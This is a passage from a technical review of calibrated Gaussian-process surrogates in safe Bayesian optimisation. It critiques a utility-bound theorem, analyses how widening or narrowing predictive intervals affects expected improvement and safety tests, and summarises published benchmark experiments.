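| At the mean (k = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k = 1 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| k = 2 | 0.023 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| k = 3 | 0.0013 | 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

The probability is at least 0.5 only for readings at or above the mean. But step 3 of the proof applies the assumption to all hypothetical readings up to f′, including those below L(x). If the candidate's interval extends two predictive standard deviations on each side, every reading below the interval has k above 2 and a probability below 0.023. With ε = 0.023, the factor would be about 440 instead of 20.

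Even that value is too high. The calibrated likelihood has a normal tail, so there is no lowest reading, and the probability tends to zero as k grows. No positive ε therefore works for all readings, and the theorem's assumption fails for every GP with normal noise and unbounded readings. If readings could not fall below 0, the lowest would be 11.3 predictive standard deviations below the candidate's mean, and ε would be about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. The assumption would then hold at the candidate, but the factor would exceed 10³⁰.

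The probability also falls as the surrogate becomes more certain. After one trial at the candidate, s drops from 0.05 to 0.035, and the probability for k = 2 falls from 0.023 to 0.0023. The theorem's guarantee therefore weakens with more data at the inputs the algorithm has evaluated most. An overconfident surrogate has the same effect, because its s is too small.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a suitable α can compensate for a wrong GP prior. In their theorem, keeping the same factor requires α to be inversely proportional to ε. But a factor of 20 requires αε = 0.1, so α must already be 0.5 when ε = 0.2. At α = 0.5, the guarantee covers no rounds if the noise has a median of zero. At the candidate, ε falls below 0.2 for any reading more than 0.84 predictive standard deviations below the mean.

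### Removing the assumption

The proof can do without ε. It needs a lower limit on G(f′), the posterior probability of a score at or below f′, and the algorithm can compute such a limit from the posterior it already has. If f′ is at or above L(x), then G(f′) is at least G(L(x)). Using this number in place of αε/2 gives

u(x, f(x)) ≥ a(x) / G(L(x)) unless f(x) < L(x)

This requires only steps 1 and 2 of the proof. The bound allows any positive value of G(L(x)), and the calibrated posterior always provides one when the interval is finite. The posterior does not have to be right, since the bound fails only if the true score lies below L(x).

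For the candidate, let the interval run from 0.66 to 0.94, with α = 0.2. Averaging the updated GP over the calibrated likelihood gives G(L(x)) = 0.0080. About four fifths of this comes from hypothetical readings below the interval and the rest from readings inside it. The factor is 1/0.0080 = 125, and the bound is −25. Removing the assumption makes the bound valid, but the earlier figure of −4 was too favourable. The original theorem would need ε = 0.08 to give the same factor.

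The factor is large because denoising makes the tail thinner. The calibrated likelihood assigns a probability of 10 per cent to readings below 0.66, but the posterior assigns less than 1 per cent to true scores below 0.66. The thinner this tail is, the less an average over the whole posterior constrains the utility at L(x).

### Comparison with the direct bound

The direct bound, u(x, f(x)) ≥ u(x, L(x)), also fails only when f(x) < L(x). Setting f′ = L(x) in step 2 gives a(x) ≤ u(x, L(x)) · G(L(x)). Dividing by G(L(x)) shows that the direct bound is at least as high as the new one. If a positive ε did exist, the new bound would in turn be at least as high as LOCBO's, so whenever f(x) is at or above L(x),

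u(x, f(x)) ≥ u(x, L(x)) ≥ a(x)/G(L(x)) ≥ 2a(x)/(αε)

The table gives the values for the candidate with u = f − 1, which is never below −1.

| Lower bound on utility | Value | Lower bound on the score | Assumption about the GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x, L(x)) | −0.34 | 0.66 | None |
| a(x)/G(L(x)) | −25 | −24 | None |
| 2a(x)/(αε), with ε = 0.5 | −4 | −3 | ε = 0.5, which does not hold |

LOCBO's value appears better than the one above it only because ε = 0.5 is false. Of the three bounds, only the direct one is informative. It is also the easiest to compute, because it needs neither an average over the posterior nor a known maximum. The bound from G(L(x)) would equal it only if, under the posterior, every score at or below L(x) were exactly L(x) and every other score had the highest utility.

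The direct bound also gives a usable lower limit on the average score. If every round had the candidate's lower bound of 0.66, and f(x) fell below it with an average probability of at most 40 per cent, the expected average score would be at least 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26. This is far below the estimated score of 0.8, but it is a possible score.

Kim and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to choose inputs by acquisition value, because a higher value raises the lower bound on the actual utility. But the direct bound can rank inputs differently. Suppose another input has an estimated score of 0.82 and a predictive standard deviation of 0.12, with an interval that also extends two standard deviations on each side. With u = f − 1, its acquisition value is −0.18, higher than the candidate's −0.20, but its lower bound on the score is 0.58, below the candidate's 0.66. An algorithm that maximises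 the acquisition value would therefore choose the input with the weaker guarantee, even though its lower bound is below the safety threshold.

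## How widening changes which inputs are chosen

An optimiser uses the standard deviation first to decide which inputs are safe to try and then to choose among them. Widening the intervals reduces the lower bound L(x), so fewer inputs pass the safety test, but it usually raises the acquisition value of uncertain inputs, so the optimiser searches further from its data. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this leads to better inputs.

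### Why expected improvement rises with the standard deviation

The formula for expected improvement is a = (μ − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/s. Both μ and s also affect z, but the terms that come from the change in z cancel, because φ′(z) = −zφ(z) and sz = μ − b. The derivatives are therefore simple:

da/ds = φ(z) and da/dμ = Φ(z)

Since φ(z) is always positive, a larger standard deviation always raises the expected improvement. The candidate's estimate of 0.8 is one standard deviation below the best score so far, 0.85, when s = 0.05. Doubling s to 0.10 raises the candidate's expected improvement from 0.004 to 0.020, but reduces its lower bound at β = 2 from 0.70 to 0.60.

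The ratio of the derivatives shows how much estimated score the optimiser trades for more uncertainty. At the candidate, an extra 0.01 of standard deviation has the same effect as an extra 0.015 of estimated score. If the best score so far were 0.75, it would have the same effect as only 0.003 of estimated score.

Widening every interval by the same factor can therefore change which input ranks first. Suppose a second candidate lies close to the best trial so far, with an estimated score of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

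| Standard deviations | Candidate's expected improvement | Rival's expected improvement | Candidate's lower bound | Input chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.70 | Rival |
| Doubled | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.60 | Candidate |
| Tripled | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.50 | Rival |

Doubling the standard deviations makes the search choose the candidate instead of the rival, though the candidate only just passes the safety test. Tripling them makes the candidate look even more attractive, but the candidate then fails the test, so the search chooses the rival again.

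In the upper confidence bound, μ + βs, multiplying every standard deviation s by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. Therefore, an experiment that widens all intervals equally can't separate the benefit of better calibration from the benefit of exploring more.

### Convex, linear and concave utility

The effect of widening on other acquisition values depends on the shape of the utility. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it gives equal weight to scores a distance d above and below the mean. The expected utility is an average of pairs,

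½[u(μ + d) + u(μ − d)]

and widening increases every d. If the utility is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the pair's average never falls as d grows. For a linear utility it stays the same, and for a concave one, which curves downwards, it never rises.

Expected improvement is convex because its utility is flat up to b and then rises. If the utility is the score itself, it is linear, so the candidate's expected utility is 0.8 however wide the interval is, and widening affects only the safety test. The upper confidence bound's utility is also linear in f(x), but it rises with s because its bonus includes s.

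Suppose a score above 0.85 adds no value to a part, so that utility is the concave function u = min(f, 0.85). Doubling s then lowers the candidate's expected utility from 0.796 to 0.780. With this utility, widening makes both the safety test and the search more cautious.

The utility for probability of improvement jumps from 0 to 1 at b, so it is neither convex nor concave. Doubling s raises the candidate's probability of beating 0.85 from 16 to 31 per cent, but lowers its probability of beating 0.75 from 84 to 69 per cent.

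Widening always encourages exploration when the utility is a convex function of the score, but LOCBO's utility theorem excludes this case because it requires the utility to have a finite maximum. Under a GP the score can be any real number, and a convex function with a finite maximum over all real numbers is constant.

### A stuck search that widening freed

Most experiments measure regret. Simple regret is the gap between the best possible score and the best score found, while cumulative regret adds up each trial's gap from the best possible score. For many of the test functions, the best score is the lowest value.

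Deshpande and colleagues give an example in which widening helps. They minimise the Forrester function, a one-dimensional test function with a shallow minimum on the left and a much deeper one near 0.8. Their three starting points miss the deep minimum, and the GP predicts a nearly constant value there with narrow intervals. The ordinary optimiser never samples that region and stays near the shallow minimum. In the calibrated run, the recalibrator detects the overconfidence after iteration 12 and widens the intervals, and the optimiser then explores the region and finds the deep minimum.

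No safety constraint applied in this test. With one, the wide intervals that made the unexplored region attractive could also have ruled it out.

For each of four functions, the table gives the lowest value the optimiser found, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the number of runs in which the optimiser found a lower value or was faster with calibration.

| Function | Dimensions | Without calibration | With calibration | Runs in which calibration did better |
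|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1 | −0.99 | −4.98 | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley | 2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Cosines | 2 | −1.597 | −1.598 | 4 of 5 |
| Alpine | 10 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 3 of 5 |

The Forrester function has a minimum of −6.02. The average of −4.98 and its standard error are close to what we would expect if calibration let the search reach that minimum in four runs but the search stayed stuck in the fifth. Output warping, which transforms the observed values before fitting the GP, found the minimum in all five runs.

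Five runs are too few to establish a small advantage. If the two methods were equally good and never tied, calibration would still win at least four of five runs 19 per cent of the time.

Deshpande and colleagues report that calibration helped on four of seven further benchmarks, made little difference on two and did worse on one. The four include the McCormick function, where calibration did better in four of five runs but made slower progress on average. Calibration was clearly better on three functions, about equal on two and worse on two when judged by average progress alone.

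They also tuned real machine-learning models. With calibration, a CIFAR10 image classifier reached a lower average error after 50 iterations, but calibration did not help on SVHN, a data set of house numbers. For a topic model, the average improved but the error bars overlapped considerably. They also noticed that the benefit gradually shrank in higher dimensions. A similar experiment in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) also started from three random points. With online calibration, it reached a lower minimum, or the same minimum in fewer steps.

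### Calibration that keeps the search near its data

The method of Stanton and colleagues can have the opposite effect on exploration, because its prediction sets tend to be infinite far from the data, which makes the acquisition value there zero. In their example, eight starting points lie in one corner of a two-dimensional space. The ordinary upper confidence bound selects an input far from all of them, while the conformal version selects one in the region where its coverage guarantee could apply.

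Their main test measured how often prediction sets contained the readings at the inputs the optimiser chose. They optimised two 20-dimensional functions, Levy and Ackley, in 25 trials each, choosing three inputs per round. The starting data came from a random corner region, so the search had to leave that region to find better inputs.

The ordinary GP's sets had reasonable coverage on random points held back from the training data, but their coverage varied wildly at the chosen inputs. The conformal sets stayed close to the target coverage on both, and the methods found similarly good inputs. Coverage on random held-out data is therefore a poor guide to coverage at the inputs a search chooses, and improving the latter did not slow this search. These results apply to noisy readings, but a safety bound has to cover the true scores.

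In two further tasks, the noise varied with the input, but Stanton and colleagues modelled it as constant in their surrogate. Over 16 trials, their method still found better solutions with fewer evaluations than two methods designed for varying noise. Those methods had to evaluate the same input repeatedly to estimate the noise, which used up much of their budget.

### Local calibration

Kim and colleagues tested LOCBO on the two-dimensional Ackley function with five random starting points. Averaged over five noise-free runs, LOCBO's simple regret was the lowest, but that of Deshpande and colleagues' quantile recalibration was nearly as low, and local adjustment added little. The method of Stanton and colleagues did no better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

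In the noisy version, LOCBO's final simple regret, averaged over seven runs, was less than half that of the same method without local adjustment. Quantile recalibration did much worse than before, as expected for a method with no denoising step.

The standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.71 at the best input to 1.10 at the corners of the search space, so the test does not cover the more dangerous case in which the high scores lie in the noisiest region. The local adjustment spread over a distance of l = 5, the best value Kim and colleagues tried on this function, so the comparison may favour LOCBO. Changing the target miss rate made little difference to any method.

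The radio test simulated a network of nine base stations serving 36 users on the ground and 28 drones. Each method started from 50 random points. LOCBO achieved about 10 per cent more average capacity than its non-local form and about 20 per cent more than either the method of Stanton and colleagues or quantile recalibration, and all of these methods beat random search.

These gains show that LOCBO can improve a search, but they don't test its utility theorem. The plots use 70 per cent confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95 per cent ones and so make differences look clearer.

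### When better calibration does not improve the search

*On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison of GPs, random forests, two Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several neural networks. The comparison covered 128 synthetic problems with 20 repetitions each and six tuning tasks with 100 repetitions each. Every run had ten random starting points and 90 further trials.

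They measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies at 20 probability levels, using 5,000 random test inputs. Calibration error was positively correlated with cumulative regret (0.28 on the synthetic problems and 0.42 on the tuning tasks), mainly because some types of model were worse on both measures. Once they controlled for model type, the correlations were −0.06 and −0.24. Only the second was statistically significant, with worse calibration going with slightly lower regret.

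The random test inputs limit what we can conclude from these correlations. On the synthetic problems, GPs had a calibration error of 0.005 with inputs chosen at random and 0.017 with inputs chosen by the upper confidence bound. But the final regret was 0.50 with random inputs and 0.03 with the upper confidence bound. Random trials gave the best calibration over the whole space because they covered all of it, including the parts that a good search soon stops sampling.

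Foldager and colleagues also changed the width directly, multiplying every standard deviation by a constant between 0.0001 and 100. They did this in the six tuning tasks, using expected improvement and 40 repetitions. Every model was best calibrated with a constant above 1, so all had been overconfident. But widening quickly increased regret for every model except the larger Bayesian neural network. GPs improved slightly before their regret rose. Narrowing did less harm and sometimes helped.

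The formula for expected improvement explains why extreme widening fails. When s is much larger than the gap between μ and b, the expected improvement is approximately

0.4s + (μ − b)/2

As s grows, the first term dominates, so the optimiser picks the inputs with the widest intervals almost regardless of their estimated scores. Foldager and colleagues found that both very large and very small constants made the search behave more like random search.

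A final experiment applied Deshpande and colleagues' leave-one-out recalibration to the tuning tasks. The table gives averages over three acquisition functions.

| Surrogate | Cumulative regret, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GP | 1.60, 1.84 | 0.0142, 0.0149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.95, 1.15 | 0.0365, 0.0418 |
| Random forest | 1.17, 1.19 | 0.0135, 0.0112 |
| Small Bayesian neural network | 3.49, 4.95 | 0.1030, 0.0937 |
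| Larger Bayesian neural network | 2.98, 3.02 | 0.1087, 0.1071 |

Recalibration increased cumulative regret for every surrogate, though only slightly for two of them. For GPs and deep ensembles it also made calibration worse.

Foldager and colleagues attribute this to small samples. If a surrogate is exactly right and N readings are independent, the observed frequency at level p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With ten readings, a perfect 90 per cent interval misses at least two of them 26 per cent of the time, and a recalibrator would then widen it unnecessarily. The recalibrator would narrow the interval when it misses none, which happens 35 per cent of the time. Under the paper's formula, a perfect model would have an average calibration error of about 0.016 on ten readings, more than the GPs' actual error of 0.0142.

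The starting data may explain part of the disagreement with Deshpande and colleagues. In their sensitivity test on the Forrester function, calibration clearly sped up the search from three starting points but slightly slowed it from ten, the number that Foldager and colleagues used. A surrogate fitted to three points can easily miss the best region, and wider intervals help the search find it. This is less likely to happen with ten points, so the extra exploration may waste trials.

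### Intervals that are too wide

A GP can be overconfident overall and still have intervals that are too wide in places. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) gives an example in which the nominal 95 per cent intervals contain less than 80 per cent of the data but are unnecessarily wide far from the data. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor would correct the overall coverage but make the wide intervals even wider.

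Their method keeps the GP's estimates but takes the interval widths from a second GP with its own length scale. It chooses the length scale that gives the narrowest intervals while keeping the required coverage on held-out data. If test inputs come from the same distribution as the N held-out points, the coverage of each quantile is within 1/(N + 1) of its target.

Capone and colleagues repeated their test 100 times on each of seven data sets. Their 95 per cent intervals were between a third and just over half the width of those from simple rescaling, with almost the same calibration error. On a data set of concrete strengths, the average width was 0.93, compared with 2.5 after rescaling and 11 for the original GP. But on Facebook comments, their method had a much worse likelihood score than rescaling. This can happen when a distribution has the right quantiles but gives very little density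 to some of the values that occur, and it wouldn't show up in the calibration error.

Narrowing the posterior reverses both effects of widening it. If the surrogate reported a standard deviation of 0.11 for the candidate when the true value was 0.05, the lower bound would be 0.58 and the candidate would fail the safety test. Correcting the width would raise the bound to 0.70, which passes the test, but would cut the expected improvement from 0.023 to 0.004.

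Capone and colleagues found that their method's effect on the search depended on the function. On Ackley, the method usually chose a shorter length scale than the standard fit, and the search explored more thoroughly, with lower simple and cumulative regret. On Rosenbrock, a function with a long curved valley, it chose a longer length scale and narrower intervals. Cumulative regret fell slightly because the search wasted fewer trials, but simple regret, which depends only on the best input found, was higher until late in the run. The coverage guarantee did not apply in either test because the optimiser chose the inputs and the method did not refit the length scales after each trial.

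### Calibrating only the tail that matters

Expected improvement depends on only part of the distribution. The improvement exceeds t when f(x) is above b + t, so adding up these probabilities gives

a(x) = ∫ P(f(x) > v) dv, taken over v from b upwards

When the aim is to minimise f, the integral covers P(f(x) < v) only for values of v below the best value found so far, so calibration errors elsewhere in the distribution do not affect this acquisition value.

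The shape of the tail matters most when an improvement is unlikely. Suppose we replace the candidate's normal distribution with a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. If the best score so far is 0.85, the expected improvement rises by only 3 per cent. If the best score is 0.95, three standard deviations above the estimate, the expected improvement becomes 13 times as large, though still small.

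The smooth method of Pion and Vazquez can represent both distributions because its tails are adjustable. The user can choose either the best-calibrated fit or a deliberately wide one based on an upper quantile of the variance. The wide fit is useful for cautious prediction, but in a search it usually encourages exploration. On a two-dimensional test function with 150 observations, their methods improved calibration at 1,500 random test points without making the estimates less accurate.

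*Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead targets the inputs that an optimiser tends to choose when minimising f. Its method, tcGP, adjusts the GP where the GP predicts low values. In experiments on standard problems, this made predictions in those regions more reliable and improved the search. tcGP builds on the same idea as *Relaxed Gaussian process interpolation* (2022), which does not require the GP to pass exactly through data outside the range of interest. Relaxing this requirement also clearly improved searches with expected improvement, although the choice of range affected how much the search explored.

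Neither kind of adjustment can replace a safety calibration. At the candidate, expected improvement depends on scores above 0.85, while safety depends on the probability of a score below 0.6. A method could calibrate the upper tail perfectly and leave the lower tail far too thin. Relaxing the fit to low scores could be worse, because those scores show where the unsafe region begins. An engineer who needs both a good search and a safety test has to check both tails.

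### Regret, safety and utility guarantees

Simple regret depends only on the best trial, not on how many trials were unsafe. A search that reaches a score of 0.95 after 30 unsafe trials has the same simple regret as one that reaches it after none.

Cumulative regret only weakly limits the number of unsafe trials. If the highest possible score is 0.95 and the safety threshold is 0.6, every unsafe trial adds more than 0.35 to the regret, so a cumulative regret of 7 over 100 trials allows at most 19 unsafe trials. An engineer working on a real system can't calculate this limit without knowing the highest possible score.

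Neither kind of regret tests a utility guarantee, because regret compares the score with the best possible one, while a guarantee compares it with the lower bound that the algorithm computed before the trial. If the lower bound is 0.90 in every round and the trial always scores 0.88, regret is low but the bound fails every time. Regret can also be high when the bound never fails, as with a bound of 0.55 and a score of 0.60 in every round.

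A direct test would record L(x) at each chosen input before the trial and count how often the true score falls below it. This is possible on synthetic functions, where the true score is known, but it needs far more runs than most search benchmarks use. At 95 per cent confidence, five runs without a failure are consistent with a failure probability as high as 45 per cent per run, and showing that the probability is below 1 per cent requires 299 independent runs without a failure.
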